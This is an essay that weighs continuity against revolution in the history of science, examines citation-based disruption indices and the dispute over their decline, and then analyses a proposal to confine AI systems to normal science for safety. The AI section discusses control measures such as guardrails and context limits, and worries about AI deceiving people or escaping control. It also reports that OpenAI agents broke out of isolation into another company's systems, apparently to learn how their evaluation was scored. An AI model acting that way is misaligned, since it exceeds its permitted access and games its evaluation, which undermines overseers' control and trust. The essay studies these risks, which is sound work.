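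Whether Copernicus borrowed the Tusi couple or reinvented it matters a great deal for deciding who deserves credit, but much less for deciding whether he broke with the past, because in either case he was solving an old problem in an old way. If he borrowed it, he used a technique that was three centuries old. If he reinvented it, he did so because he had inherited Ptolemy's models and the same objection to them.

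### Old parts in a new system

Different historians may look for continuity in different things, such as techniques, concepts, institutions or questions. Some of these can survive a change while others disappear.

In the study of motion, the technique survived but the questions changed. Heytesbury's theorem began in a book about logical puzzles, while Galileo's interest in falling bodies grew partly out of practical problems, such as the flight of projectiles and the force of machines that work by striking. In astronomy, Copernicus kept both the technique and the question of how to build the planets' paths from uniform circular motions, which Kepler later gave up.

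The history of institutions also gives evidence of both continuity and change. Universities taught the mathematical science of motion for two centuries after Thomas Bradwardine founded it at Oxford in the 1320s, according to Physics Today's *Medieval dynamics*. Around 1602 Harriot was still working through propositions from a scholastic book printed in 1509. But O'Brien (2013), in *Historical foundations for a global perspective*, argues that western European states built a new system of connected institutions for discovering and spreading useful knowledge. The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, had no medieval equivalent.

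Concepts changed more slowly than either Duhem or Koyré suggested. For Aristotle and Oresme, speed belonged to a motion as a whole, and the faster of two bodies covered more distance in the same time. Galileo still reasoned with this idea in 1638. Harriot, and later Huygens, broke an accelerated motion into more and more short steps, each at a constant speed. Such work led to the modern concept of speed at an instant, which a body can have without covering any distance at that speed. The triangle representing uniform acceleration looks the same in Oresme's work and in a modern textbook, but its vertical lines have a different meaning.

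This gradual change is the continuity thesis's strongest evidence against the claim that normal and revolutionary science differ in kind. Galileo's concept of speed lies between Oresme's and Newton's, and nobody had to abandon the old concept on a particular day. But speed is only one part of the framework. To refute the claim, historians would also have to show gradual change in the other commitments that scholars gave up, such as the belief that heavenly and earthly bodies obey different laws.

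The survival of a technique is weaker evidence against a difference in kind. Ibn al-Shatir and Copernicus could use the same combination of circles because the geometry does not depend on which body is at rest. Much of *De revolutionibus* consists of calculations that Ptolemy could have followed, yet in Copernicus's system the earth is a planet. A historian who counts the surviving techniques will find great continuity, but may still find a revolution in the purposes they serve. Kuhn's account allowed for both. He credited Oresme and the Paris philosopher Jean Buridan with a medieval theory of motion that helped Galileo see a swinging stone as a pendulum, and he treated that theory as a separate paradigm between Aristotle's and Galileo's.

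The surviving parts of the old astronomy made the change hard to recognise at the time. Erasmus Reinhold, a leading astronomer at Wittenberg, wrote on the title page of his copy of *De revolutionibus* that heavenly motion is uniform and circular, or composed of uniform and circular motions. He valued the book mainly for getting rid of the equant and made little use of the moving earth. Even an expert who had read the whole book could take it for an improvement within the old astronomy.

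### One event or several

Steven Shapin doubted that the Scientific Revolution was a single event. He opened his book *The Scientific Revolution* (1996) with the words "There was no such thing as the Scientific Revolution", though that is the book's subject. He objected to the idea of a "coherent, cataclysmic, and climactic event" (quoted in Heller's *Enlightenment Book Exhibit*), and noted that the people who supposedly made the revolution never called it one. They worked on very different projects and disagreed about method. Newton spent years on alchemy, and the economist John Maynard Keynes called him "the last of the magicians".

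Shapin's objection counts against the claim of a wholesale revolution, since there was no single set of theories, methods and practices for everyone to adopt, but it does not rule out sharp changes in particular fields. The lack of a name for the revolution at the time is also weak evidence against it, because people can take part in an event that only later generations name.

David Wootton defended the older view in *The Invention of Science* (2015). He dated the invention of modern science to the years between 1572, when Tycho Brahe observed a new star, and 1704, when Newton published his *Opticks*. He drew much of his evidence from language, arguing that Europeans had no settled word for discovery before Columbus and that words such as "fact" and "evidence" acquired their scientific uses during this period. He thought the change was more fundamental than a series of new theories because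 scholars had previously lacked these ideas.

The argument is useful because it identifies something that many fields had in common, which Shapin had doubted anyone could do. But people can have a practice before they have a word for it, as when Ptolemy checked his models against observations without a word that meant exactly "evidence". The book also started a dispute about how to write the history of science. Breen (2016), in *How to write history of science*, admired much of the book but questioned its approach to discovery, and Wootton published a long reply.

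Some sceptics have moved the break to a later date. Orthia recounts in *What's Wrong with Talking About the Scientific Revolution?* that in 1993 Andrew Cunningham and Perry Williams proposed abandoning the view that modern science began with the Scientific Revolution, and placed its origin in the decades around 1800. Most historians agree that knowledge of nature changed faster in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries than before, but many now use "the Scientific Revolution" as the name of a subject of study rather than an event.

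Historians have recently turned to the history of the concept itself. James Secord, in *Against revolutions* (2024), argues that revolutions involve force, and that by speaking of revolutions in ideas historians have hidden the real violence in which the sciences took part. Barahona and colleagues (2025), responding to him, trace the concept's influence to the politics that followed the Second World War, when the history of science became a discipline and took the Scientific Revolution as its central story. Omodeo also thinks the story is in crisis but asks which results of the older scholarship historians can save.

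These criticisms give historians reason to suspect that the Scientific Revolution appears unified partly because of how people wrote about it in the 1940s and 1950s. They are not evidence of how abruptly Copernicus or Galileo departed from earlier work, which depends on what astronomers and mathematicians believed before and after them. Historians can stop treating the Scientific Revolution as a single event and still find that astronomers replaced a basic commitment when they accepted that the earth moves.

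## Measuring how novel research is

Historians have studied only a few episodes closely enough to say what scientists gave up. In the preface to his 1962 book, Kuhn suggested another kind of evidence. He thought a revolution changes which earlier works scientists cite, so a shift in citations might be a sign of one. Databases now record the citations of tens of millions of papers, and researchers use them to score how far each paper breaks with earlier work. If normal and revolutionary papers formed two separate groups, there might be a gap in the scores.

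### The disruption index

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the best-known score in 2017. They reasoned that once a work has made its predecessors obsolete, later researchers will cite it without citing them. Among later papers, *n*ᵢ cite the work but none of its references, *n*ⱼ cite both, and *n*ₖ cite only the references. The *disruption index*, or CD index, is

*D* = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ)/(*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ).

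The disruption index runs from −1, for a work that only consolidates what came before, to 1, for a work that completely displaces it. If 30 later papers cite the work but none of its references, 50 cite both, and 20 cite only its references, the index is (30 − 50)/100 = −0.2.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, give as examples two well-known papers that contributed to Nobel Prizes. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because most later papers did not cite the models it replaced. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on a method for calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, because it applied an existing theorem that physicists went on citing.

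David Baltimore's 1970 paper is harder to reconcile with Kuhn's distinction. Baltimore found that some viruses copy their RNA into DNA, though most biologists had expected genetic information to pass only from DNA to RNA. His paper scores −0.55, well below Kohn and Sham's, because later papers usually cited his sources too. Biologists could give up this expectation and still need the earlier research on these viruses.

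A paper can also score high without changing what anyone believes. If a chemist publishes a cheaper way to measure protein and users cite it instead of the older methods, the paper will score close to 1. Jens Newig and thirteen colleagues find a similar problem in the social sciences. According to the summary of their paper in *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), high scores there usually come from relabelled ideas, missing citations and researchers who ignore other subfields.

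### A disputed decline

Park and his colleagues used the index to test whether science had become less disruptive. They scored about 25 million papers published between 1945 and 2010, and 3.9 million patents, each five years after it appeared. The average score fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers published each year hardly changed, but their share fell because the total number of papers grew.

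Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline mainly to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, *n*ⱼ and *n*ₖ are both zero, and the index is *n*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ = 1. A paper with a single citation can then score higher than Watson and Crick's paper. A fault in the plotting software had omitted 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 from the published histogram, although the averages included them. When these papers were excluded, the decline for papers almost disappeared. Holst and his colleagues also checked 100 papers listed as having no references and found that 93 did have some. Such errors were more common in older records, which made older science look more disruptive.

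In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains even under the critics' statistical model, which treats papers without references separately. The predicted score falls by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also objected to SciSciNet, the free database from which the critics had drawn their 100 papers, because it includes millions of editorials and books, among them the children's book *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. Park's team had used the Web of Science, a commercial database that contained 48 of the 100 papers and correctly listed references for 45 of those 48.

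This reply makes the critics' sample weaker evidence about the original data, but the 972,161 papers were in the Web of Science data itself. They made up 4.3 per cent of the papers scored, and each had the maximum score of 1, so they alone added about 0.043 to the average. Park and his colleagues put the average paper's score at 0.040. The measured level of disruption therefore depended heavily on these papers, whatever the reason for their scores.

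Deleting every paper without references would also be a mistake. Park and his colleagues point out that some important papers really have none, including the 1935 paper by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen that raised the puzzle of quantum entanglement.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where Holst works, announced that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected, though the published title says only that they "can partially drive" it. INSEAD, Park's business school, announced that the decline remains and that more than a hundred other studies have found one. The two sides can both be largely right, because a fall of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the original fall in the physical sciences but is not zero. This comparison is rough, since the original figure is a raw average for one group of fields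 and 0.082 is an adjusted estimate for all of them.

A separate problem is that the index can fall simply because papers cite more references. If anyone who cites a paper has an independent 2 per cent chance of also citing each of its references, about 18 per cent of those who cite a paper with 10 references will also cite at least one of them. For a paper with 40 references, about 55 per cent will. Ignoring *n*ₖ, the index therefore falls from 0.63 to −0.11. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the growth of publishing and citing distorts the trend in this way. According to The Economist, their analysis suggests that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Park and his colleagues had adjusted for the number of references and still found a decline, so the disagreement is about whether such adjustments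 are adequate.

In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) concluded that the exchange in *Nature* had not settled the debate, and blamed this partly on the restrictions that kept Park's team from sharing its data. In October, Curry still considered the dispute unresolved but saw signs of a possible compromise.

### One hump or two

If papers came in two distinct types, normal and revolutionary, a histogram of their scores might have two humps with few papers between them. This makes the distribution of scores a better test than a decline in the average, which would not show whether the two differ in kind.

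The histogram of the disruption index has a large concentration near 0 and a spike at exactly 1. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, attribute the concentration near 0 to the large number of papers, *n*ₖ, that cite at least one of a work's references but not the work. If there had been 2,000 such papers in the earlier example instead of 20, the score would have been about −0.01 instead of −0.2. The concentration near 0 is therefore partly a product of the formula.

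The spike at 1 is not good evidence of a separate revolutionary population either. Missing references explain some of it, and papers with very few citations can easily reach the maximum. Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026) add in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* that it is implausible for completely disruptive discoveries to greatly outnumber slightly less disruptive ones.

Kim and her colleagues did find two humps among papers that had won Nobel Prizes or that the American Physical Society had chosen as milestones. One group had high scores, and the other seemed not to be disruptive at all. They compared the index with a measure of their own, which represents each paper by two vectors. One vector reflects the earlier research the paper is connected to through chains of citations, and the other reflects the later research. If *φ* is the angle between them, the measure is

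Δ = 1 − cos *φ*.

A large angle means later research has moved away from what the paper built on. The two measures disagreed most on ten papers, all involving a discovery that different scientists made independently or that the same authors published in two parts.

This can mislead when two papers announce the same discovery. Suppose a hundred later papers cite both of them and nothing older. The two papers each score 1. If the first paper adds a citation to the second, all hundred later papers cite the first paper together with one of its references, and its score drops to −1. Such citations explain the most extreme disagreements, but ten cases cannot account for every low score among several hundred celebrated papers.

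Across all papers, Δ has a smooth distribution. This is evidence against two large, clearly separated groups of papers, but it doesn't rule out two kinds of paper. Two equally large groups with bell-shaped distributions of the same width produce two humps only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. A rare group is even easier to miss. If one paper in a thousand were revolutionary, a sample of 25 million would include 25,000 revolutionary papers, far fewer than are in the spike. Kuhn thought most research is normal, so he would not have expected two humps of similar size.

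The unit of measurement also differs from Kuhn's. He defined a revolution as a change in a community's commitments, which may take many papers or begin with one that looks conventional. The histogram is therefore direct evidence about whether papers fall into two types, but only indirect evidence about whether conceptual changes do.

### Unusual combinations of sources

Brian Uzzi and three colleagues took another approach in 2013. Instead of asking who cites a paper later, they asked whether the paper itself cites an unusual combination of sources. They listed every pair of journals in its references and compared how often scientists cited that pair with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random:

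*z* = (observed count − expected count)/standard deviation.

If scientists cite two journals together 40 times, and random shuffling gives an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the pair's *z* is −3, which makes it unusual. Uzzi and his colleagues used each paper's median *z* to measure how conventional its sources were overall, and its tenth-percentile *z* to measure its most unusual combinations.

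A study of 17.9 million papers found that the most successful kind combined mostly very conventional sources with a few unusual pairs. These papers were about twice as likely as average to become highly cited. This is evidence against treating novelty and convention as opposites, since one paper can have a lot of both. However, many highly cited papers are useful contributions to normal science. An ecologist who borrows a statistical technique from physics may cite an unusual pair of journals without questioning anything basic in either field.

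The measure can also miss a revolution. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity has no reference list, so it has no pairs to score.

Ashouri and his colleagues tried to combine several of these ideas in a study of American patents from 1982 to 2015. They ranked each patent from 0 to 1 for its later impact, the novelty of its sources and its tendency to displace earlier work. If the ranks are *a*, *b* and *c*, their measure has the form

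((*a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ + *c*ᵖ)/3)^(1/*p*).

The value of *p* determines how far a high rank can make up for a low one. When they adjusted the measure to pick out patents by members of the National Inventors Hall of Fame, a patent's score became its lowest rank. A patent with ranks of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 would get 0.40, although its average is 0.78. They note that the patent on the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that helped found modern biotechnology, stands out for impact and disruption but less for novelty, a difference that a single scale would hide. But the measure's standard for a paradigm shift comes from inventions that people had already chosen to celebrate, so it can't provide independent evidence that Kuhn's distinction is real.

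### Looking for Kuhn's cycle in one field

Kuhn's cycle takes place within specialties, so totals for all of science are a poor test of it. Suppose there are 200 specialties and each has a revolution every fifty years, at a different time. Science as a whole would have about four revolutions a year, and that total would look steady even though each specialty alternated between long quiet periods and upheavals. The stable number of highly disruptive papers that Park and his colleagues found is therefore compatible with the claim that normal and revolutionary periods succeed each other.

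*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this research, describes Huang and Li's 2024 study of a small field, the research on MOEA/D. This method solves problems with several competing goals by dividing them into simpler ones. Using the wording and citations of papers from 2009 to 2022, Huang and Li found that the research was becoming less disruptive. Kuhn would expect this after researchers adopt a successful model for their work. But a steady decline could also occur because good ideas became harder to find, and the study does not cover a crisis or a change of framework. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to study a field that historians agree had a revolution and check whether disruption scores rose sharply when it happened and then fell.

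The inventory also describes a larger study, in which Kara Kedrick and colleagues analysed 2.6 million papers in physics and the social sciences from 1965 to 2016. They measured how quickly concepts entered and left a field's literature, and found that faster turnover went with higher disruption scores. Turnover among core concepts fell by about 16 per cent over the period. This is some evidence that citation scores reflect changes in ideas as well as citing habits. The study doesn't show whether scientists reorganised their concepts, as Kuhn's later work required of a revolution, or only replaced one topic with another.

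### When the scores arrive

The disruption index depends on later citations, so Park and his colleagues waited five years before scoring a paper. Identifying a lasting break takes even longer. Wang Fang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site ScienceNet, describes a measure of *persistent disruption*, which finds papers that displaced earlier work and then checks whether later papers displaced them. But Sam Arts of KU Leuven warned that a paper can last in the citation network even if its ideas have no lasting influence.

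This delay is a serious problem for the advance-recognition claim, because a score that depends on how scientists responded to a paper can't be used to predict that response. When Ashouri and his colleagues say that their measure can predict paradigm-shifting inventions, they mean that it can pick them out among patents they had not used to adjust it. The prediction still relies on later citations. The delay does not affect the claim that normal and revolutionary science differ in kind, since people may recognise a difference long after it arises.

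Some information available at publication helps to predict how disruptive a paper will be. Park and his colleagues found that papers citing a narrower range of work, older work or more of the authors' own work tended to be less disruptive. Career length also has limited predictive value. In the study Wang describes, of about 206,000 scientists with careers of more than forty years, the chance that a paper would be persistently disruptive rose from about 1 per cent early in a career to about 2.2 per cent after forty years.

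Uzzi's measure looks more promising because it needs only the paper's own references and the citation patterns of the time. But Ashouri and his colleagues found that impact, novelty and disruption were at most moderately correlated among patents, so an unusual combination of sources is a weak sign that a patent will displace earlier ones. The measure also requires a finished reference list, while someone deciding whether to fund or permit a project has only a plan. The plan may not show how novel the results will be, as with Niels Bohr's plan in 1912 to correct Darwin's calculation.

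## The proposal to confine AI to normal science

People who worry about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) also have reason to ask what they can learn from a research plan. They fear an AI system pursuing goals in the world could deceive people, resist being switched off and escape human control, but they would still like AI to help cure diseases. One possible compromise is to let AI solve puzzles within an accepted framework and leave changes of framework to people.

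Nobody seems to have defended this compromise in Kuhn's terms. The version below is a reconstruction from debates about which kinds of research an AI could do safely. It has four premises:

1. An AI can do normal science without open-ended planning towards outcomes in the world.
2. Changing a framework requires such planning, or at least encourages it.
3. People can tell beforehand which kind of research a task belongs to.
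4. Developers can make an AI keep to the permitted kind.

Planning is open-ended if the system chooses its own goals and how to reach them, with no fixed limit on time or resources. A chess program plans many moves ahead, but its planning is not open-ended because it can only choose moves on the board.

If the first premise is false, an AI doing normal science is already dangerous. If the second is false, keeping AI away from new frameworks doesn't make anyone safer. The third and fourth premises concern whether the proposal is feasible, and a continuum of novelty would mainly cast doubt on the third.

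An AI could not carry out a revolution alone, because a revolution requires a whole community to change its commitments. It could report an anomaly, as Roentgen did, and leave people to change the theory. The proposal therefore has to restrict extraordinary science, the research done while a framework is in question, rather than revolutions.

### From theorems to experiments

In online conversations in 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed how much science an AI could do without pursuing goals in the world. Ngo is an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Ngo suggested training an AI to prove whatever theorems people gave it. He thought it could become far better at this than any human without caring about anything outside mathematics.

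Yudkowsky thought this might be possible. He imagined a "shallow" system that learned a huge number of patterns from practice and combined them with a very deep search. It might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach without understanding mathematics as well as people do. He pointed out that human mathematicians also have goals, proving lesser theorems on the way to greater ones, so something would have to direct the system's search.

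He considered science more dangerous, for three reasons. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific theory themselves. Scientists also make hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist would have to model that world. And they often design experiments whose results will differ depending on which hypothesis is true, which Yudkowsky counted as planning. He allowed that an AI that only analysed data it had not helped collect, such as a file from a particle collider, might be less dangerous than one that did experiments.

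This ranking does not match Kuhn's distinction. Henry Cavendish was doing normal science when he measured the strength of gravity, but he had to plan for physical causes and effects in detail. He shut his apparatus in a room and watched it through telescopes from outside, because slight air currents would have disturbed it. Einstein changed the concepts of space and time in 1905 without needing a new experiment. If the danger lies in planning how to affect the world, Cavendish's work is riskier to automate than Einstein's.

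Ngo replied that such planning is a matter of degree. An AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might be excellent at them but still lose track of what it was doing after a month. The first premise is most plausible in this form, since much of normal science requires only short plans within one laboratory.

Yudkowsky doubted that the skill would stay so limited. He argued that nobody could build a system that was very good at driving red cars but couldn't drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. The comparison assumes that planning an experiment resembles planning to gain power as closely as driving one car resembles driving another, which was the point he and Ngo disagreed on.

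### Research without an all-purpose researcher

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that many specialised services could do the work people expect from a single all-purpose AI. Other writers had worried that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for its experiments. Drexler answered that nobody has to give one system the whole problem. In biomedical research, for example, one system could model cells while others developed laboratory techniques or compared funding proposals, and people would still oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and patients' treatment. Because each task would have limited time and resources, he thought a system would not normally have a reason to acquire power or protect itself.

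Much normal science already has this structure, which supports the first premise. But Drexler wanted to limit the scope of each task, not its novelty, and he expected AI services eventually to cover the full range of research, including AI research. If many services with bounded tasks can together do everything biomedical researchers do, they might also produce a new framework that no single system planned. The second premise would then be false. Drexler acknowledged the need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in such a collection of services.

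In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) instead propose building a system with no goals in the world. This "Scientist AI" would suggest theories to explain a body of data and estimate the probability that a given statement is true. It would also suggest experiments for people to carry out, and the results would become part of the data for the next round.

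The system would favour experiments that it expected to reduce its uncertainty about which theory is true. The expected reduction is

gain = *H*(theories) − average *H*(theories given the result),

where *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* measures uncertainty in bits and *p* is the probability of each theory. Two equally probable theories give an uncertainty of 1 bit. Suppose one of them predicts a reaction with a probability of 90 per cent and the other with a probability of 10 per cent. Whatever happens, one theory will then be nine times as probable as the other, and the remaining uncertainty will be about 0.47 bits. The experiment therefore has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. If both theories make the same prediction, the gain is zero.

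A system can rank experiments by this number without wanting anything in particular to happen in the laboratory, which answers part of Yudkowsky's worry about experiments. But the number depends on which theories the system has thought of. If it is considering only versions of the phlogiston theory, and all of them predict with the same confidence that a metal will lose weight when roasted, the formula gives no reason to weigh the metal. Yet roasted metals gain weight, which was one of the theory's main problems. A system that knew only one framework would therefore tend not to look for the anomalies that could overturn it, though it might still find them by accident.

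Bengio and colleagues did not want to confine their system in this way. They thought specialised systems might be enough for most research, because most investigations concern a single domain. They hoped to use a more powerful system, still without goals, to help train specialised ones where scientists needed "a more creative generalist approach". They therefore supported the first premise but rejected the second, because they believed that even very creative science does not require an agent.

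They also described how their system could become one. If someone kept feeding its answers and new observations back into it, it could update its knowledge between questions and act on what it learned. A fully automated cycle of experiments would come close to this. The safety of the proposal therefore depends partly on people continuing to run the experiments, which could be slow and expensive even for normal science.

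### Whether a new framework requires goals

The best argument for the second premise comes from Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). Byrnes thought there were only two workable explanations of how an AI could do something as difficult as inventing new scientific paradigms. The AI might imitate skilled people, as he thinks today's language models mostly do. Such an AI would share some of their restraint, but it could not get far beyond what people had already written. Or the AI might have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them. He argued that only the second kind of AI could keep inventing new fields, and that it would be ruthless unless its designers found a way to prevent this.

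In a discussion below the essay, Byrnes imagined sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented writing, science and industry. The models would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep, because errors would build up if they kept whatever seemed right. Byrnes claimed that this selection would work only if it was ultimately based on pursuing consequences.

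This is a good reason to think that long-term progress needs some method of selection, but it applies to normal science too. A thousand years of uncorrected puzzle-solving would also go astray. Normal scientists avoid this because their framework provides checks, such as comparing a prediction with a measurement. The second premise is most plausible where researchers no longer agree on the checks, as Kuhn thought happened in revolutions. Even there, an AI could prefer the theories that predict best without having desires about the world.

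One reader objected that humans invent things without being ruthless, so an AI that imitated the whole process of human invention might not be ruthless. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a student before and after a month of studying a subject, but not the way the student learns during that month. If he is right, imitation will not be enough to develop new frameworks, and it may not be enough for long projects in normal science, since people learn during those too.

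In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky considered whether scientists make discoveries by deliberately pursuing hypotheses and tests, or through flashes of insight that have little to do with their consequences in the world. Kuhn's belief in sudden invention fits the second picture. Yudkowsky thought only the first was right, because insights come to people who have been looking in promising places and whose earlier failures have trained their intuitions.

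Kepler's long series of attempts to find the orbit of Mars supports Yudkowsky's argument. But Kepler was only trying to change a calculation. The history of science gives good evidence that new frameworks often require persistence, but much weaker evidence that they require open-ended planning towards outcomes in the world.

The weaker version of the second premise, that framework change *encourages* such planning, is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky wrote that to invent advanced nanotechnology (machines built with atomic precision), an AI would have to abandon generalisations that had guided its earlier answers, and even its earlier questions, and find new ways to represent the problem. This is close to Kuhn's description of extraordinary science. Yudkowsky asked why a system that could do this would not also notice humans and itself. He did not show that it would then act against anyone, but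 a system that questions every assumption in its field may also question the assumptions behind its instructions.

### Sorting some results from 2026

AI systems produced many scientific results in 2026, and these provide a test of the third premise. The easiest to sort concern elliptic curves, which have equations such as

*y*² = *x*³ − 2.

One solution is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at *x* = 1.29, *y* = 0.383, which is another solution in fractions. Mathematicians can generate infinitely many solutions by drawing more tangents and lines. The *rank* of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number of special ones. This curve has rank 1. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reported that AI-assisted searches had raised the record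 from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches extended a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A reviewer would have known the question and the general method beforehand, and could reasonably have called the project normal science.

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are harder to classify. For a square table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both are sums of products that take one number from each row and column. Half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 billion billion such products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that lets a computer find the determinant in several thousand steps. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The AI companies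 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of Valiant's conjecture in November, as Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

The problem was not clearly a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, because nobody knew what sort of proof would work and many specialists suspected that it would need new ideas. A reviewer who looked only at the question would still have called this normal science, because it had been a standard problem for almost fifty years. Computer checks show that the proofs are correct, but they do not show whether the proofs contain a concept that will change how other people work. In *VP ≠ VNP*, Lance Fortnow (2026) called the theorem the year's most important result in computational complexity so far, but he was judging its importance, not the novelty of its methods.

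One expert did comment on the novelty of an earlier AI proof. In August 2026 Aaronson reported in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems. One of them concerned games in which two players share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate while a referee questions them. If they have a 90 per cent chance of winning one game and play a hundred games independently, their chance of winning them all is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent. But if they receive all the questions at once, they may do better by coordinating their answers across the games. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved that their chance of winning every game still falls towards zero as the number of games, n, grows, but his bound fell much more slowly than 0.9ⁿ. The AI proved that the chance falls exponentially.

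Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof begins where his own paper stopped. It overcomes the limits of his method with techniques that he thought specialists in other branches of mathematics probably already knew between them. He wrote this within days of receiving the proof and still needed time to digest it. If his first impression is right, the AI combined existing ideas in a new way, without anyone having to give up a basic commitment. This is one expert's view of one proof, and it does not show that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP are similar.

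The model Aaronson described also disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes, so anyone who had believed the conjecture had to give it up. An instruction to settle a conjecture is the same whether the answer turns out to be yes or no, so a reviewer cannot tell from the instruction whether people will have to abandon a belief.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested an AI on work that gave it more freedom. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended tasks in AI research, while a separate coding system ran the experiments. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. The study supports the idea of separating choosing experiments from running them, though it does not show that the model lacked goals.

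Such work is hard to sort beforehand because the reviewer knows the aim but not which experiments the model will choose. Most might be routine, but one might test an assumption that everyone in the field shares. The reviewer could identify and reject that experiment only once the model proposed it.

These cases suggest that people can sort normal from revolutionary research fairly well when they know both the question and the method, and less well when they know only the question. Even a familiar question and method don't guarantee that research will stay normal, since Bohr's correction to a colleague's calculation led to a new theory of the atom.

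### Bounded questions and unbounded means

Correctly classifying a task as normal science limits the question an AI works on, but not how it answers that question. METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

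This shows that giving an AI a fixed task is not enough to prevent open-ended planning. It does not refute the first premise, which is only that an AI *can* do normal science without such planning. Drexler had argued that developers would tend to select against activity outside the task because it wastes resources, but that argument fails when such activity improves a system's score.

Developers therefore need to limit the means directly. Bengio and colleagues proposed using their Scientist AI as a *guardrail*. It would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. A guardrail for the confinement proposal would also have to estimate whether an action might call a framework into question, so it would depend on the third premise. The estimate of harm is more useful for safety, because a guardrail could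 use it to stop an AI from breaking into a computer to solve an ordinary puzzle, while allowing the AI to suggest a strange but harmless theory.

Another way to limit planning is to restrict how much information a system can consider at once. Yudkowsky considered this a sensible precaution but warned that it could fail. He recalled that developers had trained one language model on passages of about 380 tokens, or pieces of words, and found that it could handle about 4,000. A restriction during training may therefore not hold afterwards, so developers would also need to enforce it while the system was running.

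They would also need a reason to keep the limits. Byrnes expects researchers to continue until they can build AI that invents new sciences and industries, because such AI would be worth an enormous amount of money. A company that confined its own systems to normal science would not stop its competitors from building AI that goes beyond it.

Yudkowsky had a related objection to weak but safe systems. He wanted the first developers of very powerful AI to use it to prevent others from building a version that would destroy the world, and he could not see how a system limited to proving theorems or analysing existing data could do that. He compared such systems to a rock, which is very safe but cannot save the world. Confinement would give up much less if AI did not have to meet this standard. Kuhn thought that nearly all research in a mature science is normal, so an AI restricted to it could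 still do much useful work in medicine and engineering.

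## Whether the lack of a sharp line defeats the proposal

Most critics of Kuhn's divide were arguing about history, and some of their arguments don't affect the confinement proposal. People could restrict an AI to routine work even in a field where rival frameworks had coexisted for decades, so the proposal doesn't depend on the monopoly claim or the succession claim. Feyerabend's view that puzzle-solvers and critics always work side by side even fits the proposal, because AI could solve the puzzles while people did the criticism. But Kuhn thought that discontent with a theory is productive only when it is tied to a concrete technical puzzle, so people who had handed all the puzzles to AI might become worse critics.

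The critiques also do not address the premise that an AI can do normal science without open-ended planning, which is a question about machines. They are relevant to whether new frameworks require such planning, whether people can classify tasks as normal or revolutionary beforehand, and whether developers can keep to a limit.

### Where the critiques do damage

On Popper's, Rowbottom's and Thagard's accounts, research differs by degree, so there is no natural place to draw the line. If routine and revolutionary research were sharply distinct, a company could promise to keep its AI away from revolutionary work, and outsiders could tell when it broke the promise. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that enemies can agree on "no gas" more easily than on "some gas", which raises the questions of how much, where and when. Any limit on novelty other than zero raises similar questions. Each new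 task looks much like one that reviewers have already allowed, so a company under commercial pressure can move the limit a little at a time. A routine calculation still differs from a new theory of space and time, and to conclude otherwise would be the sorites fallacy, but the lack of a sharp line makes it harder for developers to keep to a limit.

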